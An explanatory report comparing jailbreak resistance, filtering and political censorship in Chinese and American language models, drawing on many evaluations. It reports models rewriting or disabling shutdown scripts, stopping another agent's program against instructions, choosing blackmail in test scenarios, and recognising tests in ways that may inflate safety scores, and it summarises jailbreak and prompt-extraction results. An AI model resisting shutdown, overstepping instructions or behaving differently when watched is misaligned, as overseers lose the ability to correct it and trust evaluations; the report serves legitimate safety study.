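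Any filters DeepSeek ran on its API in May did not stop these attacks, so the objection that testers unfairly remove DeepSeek's filters does not excuse V4 Pro's results. The objection might still apply to the chat app, which could have had filters that the API lacked.

An attack that someone had published on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, worked unchanged on V4 Pro. This is better evidence about DeepSeek than the percentages are, because the company could have tried the attack before release, just as it could have tried the common jailbreak that defeated R1-0528. A service can also filter out a known attack without retraining the model, so the difficulty of safety training only partly excuses these failures.

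DeepSeek has acted on outside reports before. SecurityWeek reports that in early 2025 researchers extracted the hidden instructions governing DeepSeek's chatbot, and that DeepSeek fixed the leak once it heard about it. That was probably an easier fix, and one that protected DeepSeek's own secrets.

Six months later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found the same contrast in a Moonshot model, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack. AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) that Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability. This should make a jailbroken answer about hacking less useful, but it doesn't make the model's refusals harder to bypass.

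#### Two ways of running the same model

A better way to measure the effect of filters is to test one model with and without them. Agarwal (2026), working alone, attempted this in August for *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, running Kimi K3 through Moonshot's filtered service and then running the published weights through another company without a filter.

Through Moonshot's service, Kimi K3 refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. With no filter, it refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. Moonshot was therefore running a filter by August, and it was a crude one, since it returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts. The filter made the service safer in a narrow sense, but the 98% figure alone would make the model seem better at recognising danger than it is. These figures don't show what Moonshot built the filter to catch.

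Other results differed more between Moonshot's service and the bare weights. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, it did so 4% of the time on the service and 22% to 26% of the time on the weights. When prompted to persuade people to help undermine human control, it tried in 7% of cases on the service and 95% on the weights.

Agarwal's Moonshot runs also had reasoning switched on, meaning that the model worked through the problem in writing before answering, while the other runs had it off. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a study of closed models, found that switching on reasoning cut the success of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. The filter may therefore explain only part of Kimi K3's better behaviour on Moonshot's service.

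Agarwal also ran a fixed set of published adversarial prompts, scored so that lower is safer. The two Chinese models did best, with V4 Pro scoring 0.032 and Kimi K3 0.048, compared with 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But three months earlier, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine had got past V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time. Agarwal's prompts were public, so a good score may show only that a model resists familiar prompts.

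#### Weak American services

In July 2026, FAR.AI also tested four American models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding universal jailbreaks in every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

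These results show that closed American services can be cheap to break, but they cannot be used to rank DeepSeek against Grok, because the tests included no Chinese models and a cost in dollars cannot be converted into an attack success rate. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If that is right, the reasons for suspecting DeepSeek of neglect also apply to xAI and Google, and a comparison that uses only Anthropic and OpenAI to represent America will exaggerate how specific the problem is to Chinese developers.

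### What Chinese evaluators have found

Chinese evaluators have less reason than CAISI to make American models look good. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) is mainly the work of researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One part of the benchmark tested 18 models, ten Chinese and eight American, with harmful requests in six categories, such as illegal activity, privacy violations and hate, first directly and then using five jailbreak methods. The table below lists some of the models, ordered by their results under attack.

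| Model | Developer | Complied when asked directly | Complied under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0.07% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.33% | 3.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.33% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1.33% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 1.33% | 30.47% |
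| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Across all 18 models, the average rate under attack is 10.9% for the Chinese models and 9.4% for the American ones, but a few very weak models account for much of both averages. The medians, which such models affect less, are 6.7% and 2.7% respectively, so the typical Chinese model was somewhat weaker. This part of the benchmark includes no OpenAI model, which may make the Chinese models look better by comparison.

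The differences within companies are larger. Moonshot's rate fell from 18% for Kimi K2 to 0.73% for K2.5, and Google's fell from 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.73% for its successor. Meta's rose from 4.33% for Llama 3.3 to 30.47% for Llama 4 Maverick. The training of each model probably matters a lot, although a company's culture could also change that much between two releases.

DeepSeek's two versions of V3.2 also differed in safety. Speciale, which the company tuned for long, difficult reasoning, complied under attack almost five times as often as the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues think this specialisation came at the expense of safety. Whether or not they are right, DeepSeek built both models from the same base, so its general attitude to safety cannot explain why one was so much weaker. The decision to release Speciale could still reflect on the company, because the model answered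 11.67% of harmful requests even without an attack. Simple testing before release would have exposed this.

V3.2's 9.6% compliance rate in Beijing is compatible with the fact that a jailbreak made for it was circulating publicly and later worked every time on V4 Pro. If the Beijing figure weights five attacks equally, one could have worked 48% of the time and the other four never, for an average of 9.6%. The attack from social media may not have been among the five. An average across attacks is useful for comparing models, but a criminal needs only one attack that works and will use it every time.

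The results were less reassuring for direct questions on scientific subjects, where Chinese and American models alike gave unsafe answers roughly a quarter of the time. In biology, however, Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers 28.2% of the time, compared with 16.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although Kimi and GLM come from different companies and the gap is modest. K2.5 was one of the best models on ordinary harmful requests, but it was not especially careful with dangerous science.

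#### Concordia AI and Fangcun AI

In November 2026, DeepSeek paid for an outside test of V4 Pro by Concordia AI, which also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the August version of the model and says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek, even though a firm that hopes for more commissions has some reason to be lenient.

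Attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails around the model improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The guardrail results are some of the most useful for interpreting the government tests because they come from comparing the same model with and without guardrails. If American filters help as much as these guardrails did, CAISI's uneven set-up for GLM-5.2 could alone have created a gap of tens of points.

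With guardrails on, V4 Pro did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. Concordia also judged V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

Some of Concordia's tests examined whether the model would accept human control. The model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

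Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found something similar in a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. It ran 34 tests in October through DeepSeek's public API and took no money from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with it.

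American models also resist shutdown, though their rates vary widely. Tong and colleagues tested whether models obey human commands to stop. They recorded violations in every case for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and V3.2-Speciale, in 33% of cases for V3.2, and in 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether DeepSeek's models are getting safer

DeepSeek's results don't establish a trend over time, because the testers used different methods. Cisco searched for a working jailbreak for each request and got 100% for R1. The Beijing researchers averaged over five methods and got 9.6% for V3.2, while FAR.AI used a few strong attacks and got nearly 100% for V4 Pro. These differences in method could account for the entire apparent fall and rise.

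Comparisons by a single tester are more reliable. Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April one. For example, the newer model was more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse than the other models tested (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

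Two Chinese groups, only one of them paid by DeepSeek, found improvement during 2026. Neither result shows that DeepSeek has solved the problem FAR.AI found in May. Concordia's adaptive attacks were still highly effective against the later version, and the AsiaOne report on Fangcun's work is mostly about how the model behaves as an agent, not whether it refuses to help criminals. DeepSeek's models seem to be improving in ordinary conditions but remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

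### Models that recognise a test

All these results are reliable only if models behave in tests much as they would in real use. They may not if they recognize that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports a study by the laboratory Neo Research, which found that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study also found this awareness in Kimi K2.6.

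This could distort a comparison between model generations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model resists shutdown in 40% of cases it takes to be real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in five, the evaluator will measure resistance of 33%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises four tests in five, the measured rate will fall to 12%, and the successor will look much safer although its real conduct hasn't changed.

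Test recognition could account for some of DeepSeek's apparent progress. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise its evaluations, and Concordia found that V4 Pro often recognised it was being tested in two standard evaluations, including one on resistance to shutdown. Test recognition may also have affected older comparisons between countries. If American models began recognising tests earlier than Chinese ones did, as Neo Research's results suggest, some of their lead in tests of agents may have come from behaving better when they recognised a test.

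Recognising a test does not always make a model behave well, however. In Agarwal's runs on the unfiltered weights, Kimi K3's output stated that it was in a test in 91% of blackmail scenarios, yet the model still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In a scenario about leaking secrets, its output mentioned a test only 36% of the time, and it never leaked anything. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might even behave worse, since nobody would get hurt.

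Testers also disagree on how to measure whether a model recognizes a test. Agarwal counted only a model's explicit statements that the scenario was testing it, and found them in 1% of V4 Pro's runs, although Neo Research had named V4 Pro as a model that could tell when it was being tested. Counting remarks in a model's written reasoning also misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that refuses every direct request or resists every hijacking attempt may do so only because it has detected a test, and this doubt also applies to CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2. V4 Pro's compliance with at least 98% of requests under attack is harder to explain away, because it complied even if it had detected the test.

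A model can also learn to recognise a test without its developer intending to deceive evaluators, so awareness is not proof of cheating. When Kimi K3 recognised the blackmail test, its reasoning often mentioned Anthropic, which created the test, and sometimes quoted the test's title. The most likely explanation is that its training data included published descriptions of the test, which Moonshot could have tried to filter out.

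### Findings that repeat across testers

The table includes the government results where they address the same point. A finding that several testers reached by different methods deserves more weight than any single percentage.

| Finding | Testers who support it | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests when nobody attacks them | Tong and colleagues; Struppek and colleagues on V4 Pro; Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine on Kimi K3.1 Pro | V3.2-Speciale complied with 11.67%; models from both countries often answered dangerous science questions |
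| Determined attacks defeat many of those refusals | Cisco and CAISI on R1; Struppek and colleagues; Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine; Concordia AI | Attacks did much less in the tests by Tong and colleagues and Agarwal, and in CAISI's cyber test of GLM-5.2 |
| Some American models are also easy to break | Cisco on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o; Tong and colleagues on Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | CAISI's safeguard comparisons named only models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
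| Recent Claude models resist attack unusually well | Tong and colleagues; *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst of four models on the fixed prompts that Agarwal used |
| Protection around a model changes its results a great deal | Concordia AI on V4 Pro; Agarwal on Kimi K3 | Agarwal changed the reasoning setting as well as the filter |
| Chinese open-weight models help with writing cyber exploits | NIST on the joint British and American test of Kimi K3; CAISI on GLM-5.2; Concordia AI on V4 Pro | American models also wrote exploits once CAISI switched off their filters |
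| DeepSeek's models became safer during 2026 | Concordia AI; Fangcun, in AsiaOne's report | Greater awareness of tests could explain part of the change |
| DeepSeek's models sometimes resist shutdown | Concordia AI; Fangcun; Tong and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the ordinary V3.2 in the Beijing test |
| Recent Chinese models often recognise tests | Neo Research, in Chow's report; Concordia AI; Fangcun; Agarwal on Kimi K3 | Agarwal found almost no explicit recognition in V4 Pro |

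## Separating political filtering from protection against misuse

In July 2026 the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) asked Kimi K3 what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and asked it to evaluate Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. According to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), Kimi K3 avoided answering and suggested changing the topic, but it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump. British and American government testers found that the same model would help with exploit development and offensive cyber operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

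Political filtering and protection against misuse need separate scores, because refusing a political question is a fault and refusing a malicious request is a success. Suppose one model refuses 90 out of 100 political questions and 10 out of 100 malicious requests, and another refuses 10 political questions and 90 malicious requests. Both refuse half of the 200 prompts, so a combined refusal rate would not show which model censors political answers and which one protects against misuse.

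Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure political filtering, because filtering includes slanted answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to several of Alibaba's smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, refused one of them and Qwen3-8B refused four, but two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. Judged by refusals alone, Alibaba would appear to have stopped filtering. But an AI judge also scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda), and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5. These scores are rough, since Frank found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do. Still, the models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, so the slant was specific to China.

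Political filtering and misuse protection also seem to be largely separate inside the models. Frank compared the internal activity that distinguishes political questions with the activity that distinguishes harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The similarity was at most 0.07 in small models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. In Z.ai's GLM-4-9B, it was 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. A developer can therefore probably strengthen one kind of refusal without strengthening the other. However, the models Frank tested all had fewer than ten billion parameters, and much larger ones may work differently.

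Tests of political filtering and protection against misuse in the same models support separating the two. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by a Swedish government agency, tested models from ten companies and found official Chinese narratives in all of them. The researchers also tried simple jailbreaks.

| Model | Political filtering | Simple jailbreaks |
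|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, in English | Light: discussed the Tiananmen massacre but followed the official line on Tibet | Worked |
| Qwen3, in English | Heavy: refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered | Mostly failed |
| DeepSeek's models | The heaviest in the study | Worked |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Heavy in the downloaded weights, lighter on Moonshot's website | Failed |

The tests were small, with about three attempts per question, but they show that a model with heavy political filtering can have either weak or fairly good protection against simple jailbreaks. Alibaba strengthened both between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so in that case stronger political filtering does not seem to have required weaker protection against misuse.

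### Filtering in the weights and filtering by the service

A user who asks about Tiananmen and gets no answer usually can't tell whether the model declined or the service blocked the exchange, but testers can look for clues in how the answer fails. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots, from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba, for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked 80 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

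The services blocked some questions before the model could answer, and others during the web search or after the model had begun writing. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer, but the browser never displayed it. In those cases the service, rather than the model, withheld the answer. An error message can also point to filtering outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek's API, which sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

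Another method is to run the same model on someone else's servers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 China-related questions to DeepSeek-R1 and to models from other developers, and measured how far R1's answers differed from the rest. R1 diverged significantly on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon's. Much of the censorship users saw in R1 may therefore have come from DeepSeek's service rather than from the model itself.

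But some of the political filtering was in the weights. The security firm CrowdStrike ran the full R1 without an outside filter, and the model refused to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 would plan the program in detail in its written reasoning and then refuse in one sentence. This is compatible with Arbabi and Kerschbaum's result, because a model can filter a few subjects heavily and still have an unremarkable average across 100 questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government.

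A service can also make a model more open. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions through Hugging Face, without internet access, and on Moonshot's international website, where it could search the web. The offline version closely followed official positions. The website gave balanced answers on Taiwan's democracy and on religious freedom, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch, but it cut off some other answers midway and replaced them with a refusal. Colville and colleagues think web access probably explains the balanced answers, though they did not test this separately. If they are right, Moonshot trained the model to follow the official line, then gave foreign customers a product whose web search partly counteracted that training.

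Trained filtering can carry over to other companies' products, but it doesn't always. Colville and colleagues tested a Japanese model that the company Abeja built on Qwen2.5, and its output on Xinjiang stated that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." However, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that output from one of DeepSeek's open models denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while output from a model distilled from it stated that there was.

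### How CAISI scores party narratives

CAISI's measure focuses on slant. Its testers ask a model politically sensitive questions and check the answers for "narrative flags", which are Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of these talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question.

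For example, if a question about Taiwan has four talking points attached and the answer repeats one of them, that answer scores 25%. A model that scores 25% overall may have repeated a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or all of them in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a model that slants everything slightly from one that recites propaganda on selected subjects. A plain refusal repeats no talking points and would presumably score zero, so the refusal rate should be reported alongside the score.

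CAISI first published a result of this kind in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, DeepSeek's models, including V3.1, echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. The announcement gives no separate score for V3.1 and no breakdown by language. A fourfold ratio could mean 4% against 1% or 40% against 10%, and users would encounter these narratives far more often in the second case.

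The December evaluation is more informative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it was about level with R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had added questions and narrative flags since September and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones, so V3.1's September result and Kimi's 26% can't be used to show a trend. Comparisons within the December evaluation are sound because CAISI also ran R1 and R1-0528 on the new questions.

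#### Why the language matters

Part of the gap between Chinese and English probably comes from the models' training text. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested a group of chatbots in which only DeepSeek was Chinese, and found that they repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. HRIC also describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten leading models, some of them not Chinese, refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. Both results could have occurred without any developer filtering content for Beijing.

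Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to find out how much such causes could explain. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and an older BaiChuan model refused 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

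The model's origin affected refusals more than the choice of language did, which suggests that Chinese training text was not the main cause. The gap between Chinese and other models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weak technology can't explain it. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the results make deliberate filtering the most plausible explanation for a large share of them.

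English-language testing can therefore miss much of a model's political filtering. Qwen2.5-7B seemed fairly open when Colville and colleagues questioned it in English, but Frank's human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of its answers in Chinese. Z.ai's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss several of the same subjects in Chinese, so those refusals weren't caused by missing information.

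A low score in English also does not mean that an English speaker gets a full answer. In July 2025 the China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. GLM-4.5 and R1-0528 named none and praised the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

### Whether the alignment deepens with every new model

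In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". Remler later attributed this finding to CAISI in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, and said it applied in Mandarin, English and other languages.

CAISI's published results don't support such a broad claim. R1-0528 was more aligned than the original R1, which fits the claim. But V3.1 came out after R1-0528, and CAISI had already tested V3.1 when it described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model. By CAISI's account, DeepSeek's alignment fell between those two releases. Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out later still, matched but did not exceed R1-0528 in Chinese, and CAISI called it "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 covered capability,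 cost and cyber misuse, so they add no alignment results.

The evidence for the claim is stronger for Alibaba. Frank's slant scores rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5, though they started so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. Colville and colleagues found a change in the same direction in English between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

Differences between developers are large. Frank also screened 46 models for how much more often they censored questions about China than matching questions about the West. Among the 38 with usable results, the gap was 74 percentage points for both Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B, between 10 and 20 for DeepSeek V3.1, 9 for Kimi K2, and zero for MiniMax. Every Chinese developer may filter to some extent, but a single trend line through their releases would mostly reflect which developer released a model most recently.

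Frank's screen also shows that small tests can mislead. Kimi K2 appeared to have a gap of 88 points with eight questions per condition, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32 questions. HRIC asked Kimi K3 only a few questions, which is enough to show that the model avoids certain subjects but not whether it avoids them more than its predecessors did.

### Insecure code after politically sensitive words

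Political training can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with Chinese politics. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by the Central European research institute CEIAS, found that some Chinese models answered questions about human rights or minorities in another country by reciting China's official positions. CrowdStrike found another possible side effect in computer code.

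CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It added a few words to the system prompt saying who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs, though this was irrelevant to the task. With 121 versions of the system prompt and five attempts at each task, every model in the study received 30,250 prompts. Another AI model then rated the security of the code. CrowdStrike ran R1 from its downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could have affected the results.

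Without any added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Most of the code was still acceptable, and a programmer would have needed many samples to notice any difference.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the instructions produced about 250 answers, so chance alone could easily move the measured rate by two or three points. The Tibet figure also seems to be the largest of many, and the largest result in a big set is usually somewhat inflated by luck. The overall pattern is more convincing, because related terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, also led to significantly less secure code.

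The AI judge is another source of error. It agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but a judge itself influenced by words like "Tibet" in the code could create a false one.

CrowdStrike found no evidence of sabotage and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that these associations then affected its work. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to confirm this explanation.

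The associations could also come from ordinary training text, in which these groups often appear in hostile or alarming contexts. Results for a group with a bad reputation everywhere, such as the Islamic State, would help test this. If the Islamic State had the same effect as the Uyghurs, general negative associations would be a better explanation than Chinese political training. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its list, but its post gives no separate result for it.

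Whatever the cause, this is weak evidence of carelessness. A developer would have had to suspect an odd connection between politics and code, then run thousands of prompts to find it. DeepSeek's actions after CrowdStrike published the result would be more revealing.

### Does skill at political filtering make weak misuse protection a choice?

Political filtering shows that Chinese developers can change what their models say when they have to. It doesn't necessarily show that they could protect against misuse equally well and have chosen not to, though DeepSeek's results in particular can give that impression. R1 refused to write harmless software for Falun Gong almost half the time, yet its successor, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test.

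This comparison is unfair because it tests R1's political filtering with ordinary requests and its protection against misuse with attacks. Nobody tried to trick R1 into helping Falun Gong, and resisting a determined attacker is much harder than refusing an ordinary question. A fair comparison would apply the same amount of adversarial pressure to both.

| | Asked directly | Under deliberate attack |
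|---|---|---|
| Political questions | DeepSeek refused about 36% in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | Testers got past the filters of five services, including DeepSeek's, in every case they tried (Ablove and colleagues) |
| Malicious requests | DeepSeek-V3.2 refused more than 99% (Tong and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with 98% to 100% (FAR.AI) |

The upper right result comes from Lantern's summary of Ablove and colleagues' paper. According to the summary, the services' political filters rely on keywords, and the researchers got all 238 blocked queries they tried past them. The table mixes different models and tests, and a model that rarely refuses political questions can still give many slanted answers. Even so, DeepSeek does not appear to have a robust technology for political control that it declined to use against misuse. Political controls and protections against misuse both work much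 better on ordinary users than on determined ones.

Political subjects are also easier to recognise than misuse. The words "Falun Gong" or "June 4" are often enough to identify one, whereas a question about a software flaw may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it. Frank found that Chinese models refused some political subjects however mildly the question was worded, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions. Blocking a whole subject is crude, but it loses a company little revenue when few customers will pay to discuss that subject. A company that blocked every question about software flaws would lose programmers, who are among its best customers.

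The argument from selective competence is stronger when the misuse protection would also have been easy to add. In early 2025, DeepSeek's API already had software that could stop an answer and return an error, yet a publicly posted jailbreak that FAR.AI tried on V4 Pro still worked through that API in May 2026. This kind of software could have blocked the jailbreak, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's failure to do so. Blocking it would not have made the model secure, however, because attackers can vary their prompts.

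In another comparison, Kimi K3 avoided the question about June 4 but helped with offensive cyber work when asked, and neither test tried to bypass its safeguards. HRIC doesn't say whether it used Moonshot's service or the downloaded weights, so a filter on the service could explain the political refusals. American models also wrote exploits when testers turned off the models' filters, which suggests that developers in both countries find it hard, or undesirable, to train a model to refuse this help completely.

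Such cases are evidence about developers' priorities, but not yet about their safety culture. Chinese developers are legally required to filter political content, so the effort they put into it shows what they do under compulsion. In Pan and Xu's tests, ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the questions in Chinese, far fewer than the Chinese models released later. This suggests that the rules increased filtering, though ChatGLM's academic origins may explain some of the difference. If the rules did produce most of the later filtering, DeepSeek may have neglected an easy defence against misuse because it cared little about the danger, or because the people who would have built it were already busy complying with the rules.

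## Working out what Chinese rules require and what they leave to the developer

Chinese rules give providers of public chatbots detailed instructions on political content and discrimination, but very few on weapons or malware. The law could plausibly have shaped the test results. How much it explains depends on what developers must do to launch a service, which products the rules cover, and what developers may choose to do beyond the requirements.

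### The regulation and its pass marks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023. As Singer and Sheehan recount, the draft would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the government softened the text.

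The final version of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A provider that discovers users breaking the law through its service must report them and take action, such as suspending them. The Measures therefore deal with misuse mostly after it has happened, and they set no standard for how hard a model should be to misuse.

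Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before they launch. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the details. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) gave developers tests to run and pass marks to reach. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025. The "GB/T" label means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it.

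Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medicine. HRIC cites a July 2026 report that found China's AI standards more widely also treat departures from party narratives as a content security risk.

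The list of 31 risks does not mention malware, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. A developer could test for them under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but it does not have to write any questions about them. A clause in TC260-003 told providers to focus on the risk that someone might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The clause came with no test, and GB/T 45654 leaves it out. TC260 may have decided that such warnings belonged in its separate governance frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654, but nothing in the standard shows who wanted the clause removed.

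| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | The 17 risks on socialist values and discrimination | None, but weekly updates |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers free of any listed risk, in a sample of 1,000 or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 risks on socialist values and discrimination | At least 95% refused, in a sample of 300 or more |
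| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and image, and subjects such as gender and health | At most 5% refused, in a sample of 300 or more |

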